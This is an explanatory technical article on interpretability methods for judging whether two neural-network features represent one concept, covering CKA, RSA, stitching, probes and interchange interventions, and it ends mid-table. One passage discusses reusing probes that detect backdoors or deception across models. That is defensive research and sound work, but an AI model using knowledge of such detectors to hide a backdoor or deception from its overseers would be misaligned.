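# When two internal features of neural networks are the same concept: interchangeability, stitching, CKA and feature matching compared

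## What does it mean to say that two internal features are the same concept?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study how a neural network arrives at its output by examining the numbers it computes on the way. They often report that some part of those numbers stands for a concept, such as "cloud" or "harmful request", and sometimes that two such parts, in one network or in two, stand for the same concept. They have no agreed test for whether two parts stand for the same concept, and a pair that passes one test can fail another. The two parts might be active on the same inputs, sit in the same arrangement relative to other concepts, or be able to replace one another while the network runs.

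### Activations, features and interventions

A neural network processes its input in a series of steps, or layers. The vector of numbers that it computes at one layer for a given input is its activation there. A language model, which predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, has a separate activation at each token. Most current language models are transformers, and in a transformer a running vector, the residual stream, passes through all the layers at each token. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the work of layer ℓ as

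h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attention_ℓ + MLP_ℓ

where h is the residual stream, the attention part brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP part (a small network inside the layer) transforms the information at this one. The stream at any depth is therefore the starting vector for the token plus everything that earlier layers have added to it.

Researchers mostly look for concepts in this vector as directions rather than as single neurons, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A direction is a vector φ with as many entries as the activation h. The product φᵀh measures how strongly the activation points that way, and if φ carries a concept, adding more of φ to h should push the network's behaviour towards that concept. Barez and colleagues treat this linear picture as a useful approximation and list counterexamples to it. Networks also seem to hold more features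 than an activation has dimensions. If so, the directions cannot all be at right angles, and a measurement along one of them also picks up a little of the features whose directions overlap with it.

The survey defines a concept as "a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" that one can recognise across contexts, whether or not people have a word for it. "Feature" is a looser term. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four uses of it, for neurons, directions, entries in a learned dictionary and components of a circuit. In all four, a feature is a part of the network's internal state, usually a direction or a small subspace of an activation, that someone proposes as the carrier of one piece of information. The proposal can be correct but incomplete. For example, a direction that controls whether a model refuses requests may be only one of several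 places where the model represents refusal.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on labelled examples to read a concept from activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network, trained without labels, that approximates each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary, h ≈ Dz, where the columns of D are the feature directions and most entries of z are zero. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) points out that it is not obvious in advance which concept a feature encodes. People or language models label each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it, so when two SAE features have the same label, the only evidence that they encode the same concept may be that similar text activates both. A steering vector is a vector that researchers add to the activations to push the model's behaviour towards or away from a concept.

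Probe accuracies and SAE labels come from watching a network run. An intervention changes an activation in the middle of the run and records what happens to the output. The difference matters because a network can carry information that its later layers never use, and a probe will read that information perfectly well. One way to test for use is to remove the probe's direction w from the activation,

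h̃ = h − (hᵀw / ‖w‖²) w

and see whether performance on the task suffers. If it does, the network was relying on something along that direction. If it does not, little follows, since the network may hold the same information elsewhere.

### Where the question comes up

The easiest case is a single model on different inputs, such as checking whether it uses the same "France" feature when asked for the country's capital and when asked for its language. Both activations are in the same space, so one can compare the two candidate features directly or test a single feature on both inputs. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) took the second approach with nine models that handle images and text. It held the directions for a country fixed across seven questions and found that, within each model, the same directions could influence the answers to different questions.

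Two training runs of the same design produce spaces with the same number of dimensions, but their axes need not correspond. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) credits a 2016 study of image networks with first asking directly whether separate runs learn the same representations. The study found low-dimensional subspaces that recurred across runs, though the particular basis vectors within them did not. According to Barez and colleagues, two SAEs that differ only in their random seed often share fewer than half of their features. If two networks yield different lists of features, some of the difference may come from the SAEs.

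Two different models may have activations of different sizes. The cosine similarity between a direction with 4,096 entries and one with 2,048 is undefined. Anyone comparing the models must either learn an alignment map, a function that translates one model's activations into the other's, or compare only relations within each model. The choice of map is an assumption about what counts as the same, and a flexible enough map can make different features appear to match.

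### Four candidate criteria

The least demanding criterion is that two features are active on the same inputs. *SharedSAE* (2026), which learns one feature dictionary for four language models, reports a median correlation of 0.72 between a feature's values in different models, over 23,224 features. Such correlations depend on the inputs. In a collection of weather reports, for example, a feature for thunder and a feature for lightning would look much alike.

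Sameness of geometry means that a concept has the same relation to other concepts in both places. *From Stories to Features* (2026) took vectors for 1,036 concepts, computed the cosine between every pair within each model (536,130 pairs) and compared the results across models, which requires no alignment map. Within one model, the geometric test can simply be the cosine between the two features. A high cosine shows that they write in similar directions, but *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) notes that the cosine does not test whether they are active on the same tokens or whether one changes the other.

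A third proposal is that two features are the same concept if the same probe can read both. A probe for one model does not fit another model's coordinates, so *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) compares probes through a shared abstract space. It starts from two models with identical outputs and constructs a space of properties that probes can detect. The probe-readable part of each model corresponds exactly to this space, and two probes detect the same concept if they correspond to the same element of it. For real models, whose outputs differ, the correspondence is approximate.

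Two features are interchangeable if replacing the value of one with the value of the other has the effect we would expect if they were the same concept. Suppose a network is counting three objects in a picture, and a researcher inserts the value that a supposed "number of objects" feature took on a picture of five. The network should then answer "five". This swap is called an interchange intervention. Interchangeability is the only one of the four criteria that requires an intervention, and the only one that tests what the rest of the network does with the feature. It is also the most laborious to test, because the researcher has to predict what each swap should do.

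### Concepts, layers and algorithms

People who say that two networks "represent things the same way" may mean that two features are the same concept, that two layers are similar overall, or that two models use the same algorithm, but none of these claims implies the others.

Much of the evidence concerns layers. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) gives a score from 0 to 1 for how far two layers agree on which inputs are alike, and representational similarity analysis (RSA) makes a related comparison. Model stitching joins the early layers of one network to the late layers of another through a small trained layer, to see whether the combination still performs the task. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, give a precise account of what such comparisons are after. Call the two layers' activations Z₁ and Z₂ and the task's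 answer Y. The layers are functionally similar for that task if

I(Z₂; Y | Z₁) = I(Z₁; Y | Z₂) = 0

which means that neither layer holds any information about the answer that the other lacks. Replace Y with the whole input X and the condition becomes representational similarity. That version is stronger. Two layers that preserve the same information about the input must preserve the same information about anything computable from it, but two layers can agree on whether a picture contains a cat while only one of them keeps the colour of the sofa. Functional similarity also needs a successful stitch in each direction, and the verdict depends on the permitted map: layers that look different under a rigid map may be equivalent under a more flexible one.

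A layer's overall geometry can also mislead about what the network does. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) shows how to make a layer's pattern of similarities match a reference network's arbitrarily closely without changing the function, by adding features that have no effect on the output and amplifying them. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) shows that in simple linear networks the next layer can cancel out a change in the previous one, so being able to predict one network's activations from another's does not necessarily mean that the two compute the same thing.

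Those examples are constructed, but *Do Foundation Models Know Geometry?* (2026) studied trained networks. It compared how well probes could read physical measurements from eight vision models, and across the 28 pairs of models, CKA had no detectable correlation with the difference in probe accuracy (ρ = 0.03). SigLIP 2 and CLIP had a CKA of only 0.412 but almost equal accuracy, while DINOv2 and DINOv3 had a CKA of 0.881 and a larger difference in accuracy. Equal accuracy is weak evidence of a shared concept, since two probes can do equally well in different ways, but the result shows that a similarity score for whole layers reveals little about any one quantity that probes can read from them.

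Whether two models use the same algorithm is a separate question. Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, the idea that separately trained models converge on similar algorithms, from strong universality, the idea that their internal representations converge too. They find less support for the strong version. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) introduces a test for shared algorithms. The test generates variants of each model that should preserve its algorithm, then checks whether a model's layers resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other model. The resulting score, called congruity, is near 1 when these similarities do not distinguish one model from the other.

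Their first trial used a task with known answers, deciding whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. They wrote six solutions by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 variants of each, all at least 96% accurate. Congruity averaged 0.43 among the different sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting. They then tested two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Earlier work had found that the families solve this task with different circuits. Congruity was 0.13 between families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. Both families must somehow register that John appears twice, but the score doesn't show whether they use interchangeable features to do it.

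| Method | What it compares | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| CKA and RSA | Two whole layers, by which inputs they place close together | The layers are similar overall |
| Model stitching | Two whole layers, by whether one can supply the other's late layers | The layers are similar for the task in question |
| Feature matching | Single features, by their activity, direction or effects | The features are one concept |
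| Interchange intervention | A single feature or subspace, by the effect of a swap | The features are one concept; many swaps together can support a shared algorithm |
| Congruity (Sun and Toneva) | Two models, each with a set of variants | The models use the same algorithm |

### Sameness by causal role

Functionalism is an earlier philosophical version of the idea behind interchangeability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) describes it as the doctrine that a mental state's type depends on its role in a larger system, regardless of its internal constitution. In the usual simplified example, pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce distress and wincing. If certain nerve fibres play that role in humans and silicon plays it in a Martian, both the humans and the Martian can be in pain.

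Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, apply the idea to networks. Their example is a task with two pairs of objects, where the question is whether the relation within the first pair, same or different, is also the relation within the second. A natural algorithm computes one variable for each pair and then compares them. The variable for the second pair stands for "these two are the same" because it carries that information, because the rest of the algorithm uses it, and because it can be wrong. If it is set to "different" when the objects match, the final answer goes wrong too. On the functionalist suggestion, a part of a neural network that plays this role would inherit the content. Geiger and colleagues accept this as a minimal account, but do not think causal role is enough if one also wants to predict what the network will do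 on new inputs.

In his 1998 theory of concepts, the philosopher Jerry Fodor held that concepts act as mental causes and effects, and that two people who share a concept have instances of literally the same type. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (Lovering and Pavlick, 2022) turned some of Fodor's conditions into tests, using artificial images whose 18 classes combined eight simple concepts such as "oval" and "fuzzy". Probes for the simple concepts worked on classes the probes had not been trained on, which suggests that the networks reuse one representation of a concept across classes. But erasing a simple concept did not reduce labelling to chance for exactly the classes that include it, as the causal test required. The erasing method removed only one linear direction, so it may be partly responsible for this result.

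Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected to the geometric criterion in 1992, arguing that similarity could not define shared meaning across brains with different numbers of neurons and connections. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on connectionism, Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell replied by showing how to compare networks of different structure, and found that such networks developed strongly similar activation patterns when trained on the same task. Francisco Calvo Garzón then objected that two people know very different things about their grandmothers, so if everything they know goes into the concept, their concepts of "grandmother" will hardly match. The entry describes this as a deep problem for any theory that defines meaning by functional relations, which includes interchangeability. Swapping features between two models can only test the consequences that someone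 has decided belong to the concept.

### Moving a detector to another model

Whether two features are the same concept matters for AI safety when a team wants to reuse a detector on a new model. Simple probes can detect a hidden backdoor in a language model even when their training examples contain neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, as Barez and colleagues recount. To reuse such a detector, whether for a backdoor or for deception, the team has to translate its direction into the new model's activations and then trust that the translated direction represents the same concept there.

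How much evidence we need before treating two features as the same concept depends on the use. *From Stories to Features* concludes that, for broad questions about which concepts cluster together, any one of its three models can serve as a proxy for the others. Detecting deception requires more evidence than a match in how concepts cluster. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026), which tests whether three interpretability tools carry over across 110 pairs of models, cites an experiment by Syed (2026) that mapped a direction for misalignment across four model families. The mapped direction changed the receiving models' behaviour, but random directions changed it about as much. Without that comparison, the experiment would have looked like a successful transfer.

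## What do correlation and CKA measure, and what can they miss?

To compare two single features, one can record their activations on the same inputs and compute the correlation. Whole layers are harder to compare, because the fifth neuron of one network doesn't correspond to any particular neuron in another. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) and centered kernel alignment (CKA) don't require matching neurons, because they compare the pattern of similarities between inputs in each layer.

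### From correlation to CKA

RSA comes from neuroscience, where researchers use it to compare brain areas, individuals and species. For each layer, it measures how similar the activations are for every pair of N inputs, which gives an N × N table. It then compares the two layers' tables, typically by correlating their entries. If both layers represent a picture of a cat similarly to a picture of a dog and differently from a picture of a lorry, the tables agree on those three inputs, even if the layers have different numbers of neurons.

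CKA is a close relative, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed as a way of comparing neural networks. Put one layer's activations in a matrix X, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, and the other layer's in Y. Subtract from every column its mean. Then linear CKA is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

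where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The matrix YᵀX holds the covariance (times a constant) of every neuron in one layer with every neuron in the other. Its squared norm is also what one gets by multiplying the two layers' tables of dot products, XXᵀ and YYᵀ, entry by entry and adding up the results. The numerator therefore measures how far the two similarity tables agree, and the denominator scales the answer to lie between 0 and 1. If each layer has only one neuron, CKA is simply the square of their correlation.

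Rotating a layer or multiplying all of it by a constant doesn't change its CKA with another layer. As an example of rotation, a layer with neurons (a, b) has a CKA of 1 with a layer whose neurons are (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, though the individual neurons differ. But stretching a single direction changes CKA, even though the next layer could undo the stretch by shrinking the corresponding weights.

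Kornblith and colleagues had two reasons for wanting a measure that responds to stretching. First, a measure unaffected by every invertible linear change gives the same result for any layer with at least as many neurons as there are inputs, so it is useless for wide layers. Second, how much activations vary along each direction seems to carry information. Networks that start from different random weights develop similar large principal components (the directions in which activations vary most), and distances between activations are useful in practice.

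The price is that large directions dominate. One can rewrite CKA in terms of principal components:

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / (√Σλᵢ² · √Σμⱼ²)

Here λᵢ is the variance of the i-th component of X and uᵢ is the pattern of its values over the inputs, while μⱼ and vⱼ are the same for Y. The formula weights the match between uᵢ and vⱼ in proportion to the product of their variances. It does not take into account what the network does next.

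### Worked examples

Suppose s, t, m and n are uncorrelated signals with variance 1. Each layer has two neurons, and the rest of the network uses only the first.

Linear CKA can be almost zero for two networks that behave identically. Suppose both networks output s, and their hidden activations are X = (s, n) and Y = (s, 10m), where s, n and m are uncorrelated and have mean zero and unit variance. Only the first neurons covary across the networks, so ‖YᵀX‖² = 1 if we divide each matrix product by the number of inputs. With the same scaling, the norm of XᵀX is √2 and that of YᵀY is √(1 + 100²) ≈ 100, which gives a CKA of about 1/(1.414 × 100) ≈ 0.007.

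Now let X = (s, 10n) and Y = (t, 10n), where s and t are unrelated. One network outputs s and the other outputs t. Neither uses its second neuron, but the two second neurons have identical activations, so the numerator is 100² = 10,000, the denominator is 10,001, and CKA is 0.9999.

| X | Y | Outputs | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| (s, n) | (s, 10n) | identical | 0.71 |
| (s, n) | (s, 10m) | identical | 0.007 |
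| (s, 10n) | (t, 10n) | unrelated | 0.9999 |

In the last row, the signal that matters makes up about 1% of the layer's variance, but replacing it entirely lowers CKA by only 0.0001, because CKA depends on the squares of the variances. RSA on ordinary distances has the same problem, since the unused neuron contributes on average 99% of the squared distance between two inputs.

CKA is exactly 1 only if one layer is a rotated and rescaled copy of the other, in which case anything a linear probe can recover from one layer can also be recovered from the other by a linear probe. If the score is even slightly below 1, a particular direction in one layer may not be recoverable from the other.

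A single unusual input can distort the score in much the same way. For example, two layers of one neuron each might have unrelated values of variance 1 on a thousand inputs. Adding one input on which both neurons take the value 100 raises CKA from about zero to about 0.83, even though the neurons' values are still unrelated on the other thousand inputs.

### Tests of reliability

You can only test a similarity score on cases where you already know the right answer. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark for such scores, distinguishes two ways of getting them. One is to compare the score with differences in the models' predictions, and the other is to construct groups of models that should be alike.

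Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image classifiers with the same ten-layer design from different random starting weights. For each layer of one network, they found the layer of another with the highest similarity score and counted how often it was at the same depth. Linear CKA matched layers correctly 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and 15.1% for the best variant of canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older method that finds the most correlated combinations of neurons. On transformers, all the methods did reasonably well.

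This is good evidence that CKA can find corresponding layers, but weaker evidence that everything inside those layers corresponds. Kornblith and colleagues found that the subspace shared by two of their networks was much smaller than the layer. Near the output, it had about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes.

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested whether similarity scores change when a layer loses information. They took the last layer of BERT, a language model, and deleted its principal components, starting with the smallest. For each measure, they used the difference between two BERT models that differ only in their random seed as a threshold. The difference measured by CKA did not exceed this threshold until 97% of the components were gone, when the accuracy of a probe for positive or negative sentiment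 had fallen from 80% to 63% (guessing gives 50%). Procrustes distance, which is the difference that remains after rotating one layer to match the other as closely as possible, exceeded its threshold at about 85%, when the probe's accuracy was 70%. A weighted version of CCA exceeded its threshold at about 55%, when the probe's accuracy was 75%.

The weighted CCA had the opposite fault. It rated the seventh layers of two BERT models as further apart than the seventh layer was from any other layer of its own network. So Ding and colleagues also measured how well each score tracked differences in what the networks could do, as a rank correlation:

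| What varied | Measure of function | CKA | Procrustes | Weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and depth of layer | Probe for sentiment | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Seed and deleted components | Probe for sentiment | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on unfamiliar sentences | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on a numerical stress test | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

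CKA was the best of the three scores on the depth task and the worst on the next two. All three were close to useless on the numerical test, so switching to another similarity score would not solve the problem.

### How free is a network's geometry?

The two-neuron examples are artificial, but such mismatches can also occur in a network that performs a task perfectly. *Not all solutions are created equal* derives exactly how much the hidden activations of a two-layer linear network, ŷ = W₂W₁x, can vary without changing its output. Multiplying W₁ by any invertible matrix Q and W₂ by its inverse leaves the output unchanged, because W₂Q⁻¹QW₁ = W₂W₁. The hidden layer can also carry parts of the input that are irrelevant to the task, provided that W₂ cancels them. Together, these allow almost any pattern of similarities between hidden activations. In one example, the network places items in a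 hierarchy without error, while its hidden activations for those items form the shape of an elephant.

If a network must have the smallest possible weights, or the smallest hidden activations and output weights, the training data completely determine the similarity table, and RSA gives a stable result. Without these constraints, the RSA correlation varied unpredictably across sets of weights that compute the same function. A network with the smallest weights also did not perfectly match one with the smallest activations, even when both computed the same function.

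So a lot depends on which solutions training finds. The paper proves that, in these networks, robustness to noise in the weights favours the constrained solutions, but good performance on new data and robustness to noisy inputs do not. Nonlinear networks have a similar freedom. The researchers trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits, then rearranged its hidden activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted label of any training image.

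*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested how ordinary training affects the CKA between runs of a linear autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. It counted two runs as matching if their CKA was at least 0.99. With plain gradient descent, none of 48 pairs matched at any finite sample size, and none of 500 did in the limit of infinite data. With weight decay, which penalises large weights, runs matched reliably from about 4,000 training examples. Small starting weights had the same effect. In this model, a low CKA between two runs may therefore reflect the training recipe rather than a difference in what the networks learned. The paper's theory carried over only partly to image classifiers, where several of its predictions failed. For example, the inputs' neighbours matched across runs without weight decay more reliably than predicted.

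### The Platonic representation hypothesis

The strongest case for geometry comes from models that nobody designed to match. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which is that networks converge on a shared representation of reality as they become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. In the idealised version, the models all have the same distance between any given pair of inputs. If that happened in practice, we could identify a concept by its position among other concepts, much like identifying a city from its distances to other cities.

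The evidence was much weaker than the hypothesis. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 pairs of images and captions from Wikipedia, gave the images to vision models and the captions to language models, and computed mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, which is the share of an item's ten nearest neighbours in one model that are also among its ten nearest in the other. The overlap was higher for more capable language models. According to *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026), Huh and colleagues chose this measure after finding only a "weak trend of alignment between models" with CKA.

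Even that trend may be partly an artefact. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that unrelated layers have a CKA above zero when the number of inputs is small, and that the excess grows with the width of the layers. Shi and colleagues give the expected value after randomly re-pairing the inputs:

E[CKA] = √(P_X P_Y) / (N − 1)

where P = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ² is a layer's effective number of dimensions. Two layers with 100 effective dimensions each would score about 0.1 on 1,024 inputs by chance alone. Researchers also commonly report the highest score over all pairs of layers, which favours deeper models because they have more pairs to choose from.

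Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling which caption went with which image, recomputing the highest score each time, and measuring how far the real score exceeded the shuffled scores. Over 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation with language-model capability dropped from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA but stayed near 0.85 for neighbour overlap. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them, and named this weaker claim after Aristotle.

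Koepke and colleagues then asked how close those neighbours are. Among 1,024 items, the nearest neighbour of a picture of a car may be only loosely related to it, because the collection contains nothing closer. With millions of items, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. For one pair of models, overlap among the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million, but overlap remained stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection. The models therefore agree on broad categories but organise the details differently.

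Shi and colleagues found the same pattern with collections of up to 16,384 images. Overlap between vision and language models fell steeply as the collection grew, but it fell more slowly between pairs of vision models and hardly at all between copies of one language model trained from different seeds. Fine geometry may therefore be a reasonable guide to shared structure between closely related models, even though it is a poor one between a vision model and a language model.

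Researchers still disagree about whether large-scale geometry converges. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that neighbour overlap looks at small scales and ignores exact distances, while CKA looks at large scales and uses exact distances. To separate the effect of scale from that of exact distances, the paper compares minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that connect all the inputs. More capable models also agreed more on these links, but the trend flattened as the link lengths were required to match more closely. This would mean that large-scale structure converges if exact distances are ignored. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links shared by vision and language models join an input to its nearest neighbour, so most of this evidence repeats the local result.

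Shi and colleagues also object to the correction by Gröger and colleagues. Shuffling produces the highest chance scores in the layers with the most effective dimensions, which need not be the layers that match best on the real data. The correction can therefore grow faster than the score as models get larger. In the LLaMA-1 family, it changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85, though that family had only three sizes, too few to establish a trend either way. But when Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the correction did not change the direction of the trend in any of the four families they studied.

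Preprocessing mattered at least as much. Huh and colleagues had trimmed extreme activation values before comparing models. In the middle layers of the BLOOMZ family, the correlation between CKA and model size was 0.70 with trimming and −1.00 without it. The trend in neighbour overlap also reversed. Because the direction of these trends depends on how extreme values are treated, they do not yet show how models represent the world.

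The evidence still shows that vision and language models represent broad categories in similar ways. This makes shared concepts such as "car" more plausible, but it gives much less support to claims about fine distinctions, such as the one between a harmful request and a harmless question on the same subject. None of these studies altered an activation, so they cannot show whether either model uses the shared structure.

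### The case for using CKA anyway

CKA needs only activations from two models on the same inputs. It doesn't require a task, labels, a trained map between the models or the ability to intervene on their internals, whereas stitching and interchange interventions each require some of these. A researcher can compare every layer of one model with every layer of another in a single pass over the data, then decide where to run a more demanding test.

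Other methods have confirmed some findings from CKA used this way. Kornblith and colleagues found that in an image classifier made eight times deeper than the original, more than half of the layers looked very similar to the last one by CKA. They then trained a classifier on each layer and found that accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network, which confirmed that the later layers were adding little.

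*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (Brown, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) studied BERT models that did almost equally well on ordinary test sentences but very differently on sentences designed to expose reliance on a shortcut. Using only the ordinary sentences, CKA distinguished pairs of models from the same group from mixed pairs and located the difference in the later layers, and stitching gave the same result. The models came from the same collection of 100 on which Ding and colleagues had found a correlation of only 0.46, averaged over all twelve layers. Including the early layers in that average may have hidden some of the signal, because the models hardly differ there.

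*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (Insulla, Huang and Rosasco, 2025) gives CKA some theoretical support. It shows that kernel alignment, the family of measures that includes CKA, can be used to bound how much worse a stitched model performs, provided that the receiving layers do not react too sharply to small changes in their input. The bound has to be loose in some cases. For example, with X = (s, 10n) and Y = (t, 10n), CKA is 0.9999, yet no stitching layer can recover t from X, because X does not contain it.

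CKA also depends on how many inputs are used and what they contain. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA between image models stabilized at about 10,000 images, roughly ten times the number of inputs in the Wikipedia comparisons. A version of CKA that gives more weight to small distances needed 30,000. But adding more inputs of the same kind does not help CKA detect differences in a feature that rarely varies. If hardly any of the texts involve deception, a deception feature will contribute almost nothing to the variance, and two models could differ completely on it without a visible change in CKA.

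## How does swapping internal states test for a shared concept?

Unlike CKA and RSA, an interchange intervention replaces an activation while the network is running. If the replaced activation stands for a concept, a researcher can predict what the network should output after the replacement, then check the prediction.

### One swap, step by step

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the method with a network that adds three numbers from 0 to 9. Suppose the network always gives the right total. We still don't know how it gets there. One hypothesis is that it adds the first two numbers, holds their sum in some part L, and then adds the third. The test of that hypothesis goes as follows:

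1. Run the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3). It outputs 6.
2. Run it on a source input, (4, 5, 6), and record the activation of L. If the hypothesis is right, this activation stands for 4 + 5 = 9.
3. Run the base again, but replace the activation of L with the recorded one.
4. Let the rest of the network finish its computation as usual.
5. Compare the output with the prediction, which is 9 + 3 = 12.

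We get the prediction by making the same swap in the hypothesised algorithm, where we know what every variable does. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) calls this operation activation patching, its other common name. Researchers who use that name often want to know only whether a component matters. They insert its activation from a corrupted input into a normal run to see whether performance drops, or insert its normal activation into the corrupted run to see whether performance recovers. An interchange intervention also requires a hypothesis about what the component stands for, because without one there is no prediction to check.

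An output of 12 supports the hypothesis, but this pair of inputs can't rule out some of its rivals. If L held the sum of the first and third numbers, and the network added the second one later, the swap would give 4 + 6 + 2 = 12 as well. Another source, (5, 0, 9), separates the candidates:

| What L holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (5, 0, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of first and second | 12 | 8 |
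| Sum of first and third | 12 | 16 |
| Sum of second and third | 12 | 10 |
| First number only | 9 | 10 |
| Nothing that the network uses | 6 | 6 |

### Interchange intervention accuracy

Since one swap proves little, researchers run many and report the share that gave the predicted output. This is the interchange intervention accuracy:

IIA = (1/n) Σ 1[ N(b; L ← L(s)) = A(b; S ← S(s)) ]

Here N is the network, A is the hypothesised algorithm and S is the variable that L supposedly holds. The sum runs over n pairs of a base b and a source s, the arrow means "replace with", and 1[·] is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if they don't. Here are five made-up swaps in the adder:

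| Base | Source | Output before swap | Predicted output | Actual output | Agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | (4, 5, 6) | 6 | 12 | 12 | yes |
| (4, 5, 6) | (1, 2, 3) | 15 | 9 | 9 | yes |
| (1, 2, 3) | (5, 0, 9) | 6 | 8 | 8 | yes |
| (5, 0, 9) | (1, 2, 3) | 14 | 12 | 14 | no |
| (2, 2, 7) | (1, 3, 0) | 11 | 11 | 11 | yes |

Four of the five agree, so IIA is 0.8. But in the last row the base and source have the same sum for their first two numbers, so the output should not change, and a swap that did nothing would also have passed. Without that row, IIA is 0.75. Geiger and colleagues call a pair "impactful" if the swap should change the output. A test with too few impactful pairs can give a high score to a part that does nothing.

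Pairs in which base and source agree on the hypothesised variable are still useful. Swapping L between them should leave the output unchanged, so a change suggests that L holds other information. For example, if L held the total of all three numbers, inserting its value from (1, 3, 0) would change the output from 11 to 4. The causal scrubbing method relies on swaps of this kind.

The score also needs a baseline. The adder has 28 possible outputs, so accidental agreement is rare, but on a balanced yes-or-no task, guessing gives an IIA of about 0.5. If every source is identical to its base, the swaps change nothing and IIA becomes ordinary accuracy. The Stanford AI Lab points out in an introduction to the method that a network can have perfect accuracy on ordinary inputs but an imperfect IIA, which means it solves the task in some way other than the hypothesised one.

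With language models, researchers usually count a swap as successful if the most probable next token is the predicted one. This ignores partial effects. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) uses a graded measure for swaps between two contexts of an ambiguous word:

D(P_swap ‖ P_base) / D(P_swap ‖ P_source)

where each P is a set of next-token probabilities and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The ratio is far above 1 if the swap has moved the predictions away from those for the base and close to those for the source. That is a sensible target when the swap replaces the word's whole activation. For a single concept it is usually the wrong one. In the adder, a successful swap of L gives 12, which is neither the base's output (6) nor the source's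 (15).

### A perfect copy that does nothing

Geiger and colleagues also constructed an adder that contains a perfect record of the sum of the first two numbers and never uses it. For an input (x, y, z), its three hidden neurons compute

h₁ = x + y,  h₂ = x + y + z,  h₃ = z

and the output weights are (0, 1, 0), so the output is simply h₂. The correlation between h₁ and the sum of the first two numbers is exactly 1, and a probe can read the sum from h₁ without error. On the base (1, 2, 3), the hidden activations are (3, 6, 3). Inserting the value of h₁ from (4, 5, 6) changes them to (9, 6, 3), and the output is still 6.

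Changing the output weights to (1, 0, 1) makes the output h₁ + h₃, which is still the right total for every input, and leaves the hidden activations unchanged. The two hidden layers therefore have a CKA of 1, and the two networks always give the same answers. In the new network, however, the same swap gives 9 + 3 = 12. Both networks hold the sum in h₁, but only the new one uses it. Comparing their unaltered activations and outputs could not reveal this difference.

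Something similar seems to happen in trained networks. Geiger and colleagues trained BERT to judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread", which contradict each other. They then looked for where BERT represents the relation between the sentences' object phrases. They could decode this relation with a probe at nearly every location they tried, but swaps had the predicted effects at only a few.

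### Why deletion and steering are weaker evidence

Deleting a feature (ablation) can show that the network relies on it. But Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out in *Causal Abstraction* (2025) that ablation doesn't show how a network uses a concept. For example, deleting a "number of objects" feature might make a network miscount, but so might deleting a feature for where the objects are. Only a swap tests whether swapping in the value for five objects makes the network answer "five".

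Steering can change the output through a part of the network that normally carries no information. Suppose the adder had a spare neuron that is 0 on every input but whose value the network adds to its output. Adding 6 to that neuron on the base (1, 2, 3) would give 12, the same output we predicted for swapping L. Swapping the spare neuron would replace 0 with 0 and leave the output unchanged. Geiger and colleagues conclude that a successful interchange analysis implies some ability to control the network, but not the reverse.

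| Intervention | New value of the feature | What an effect supports |
|---|---|---|
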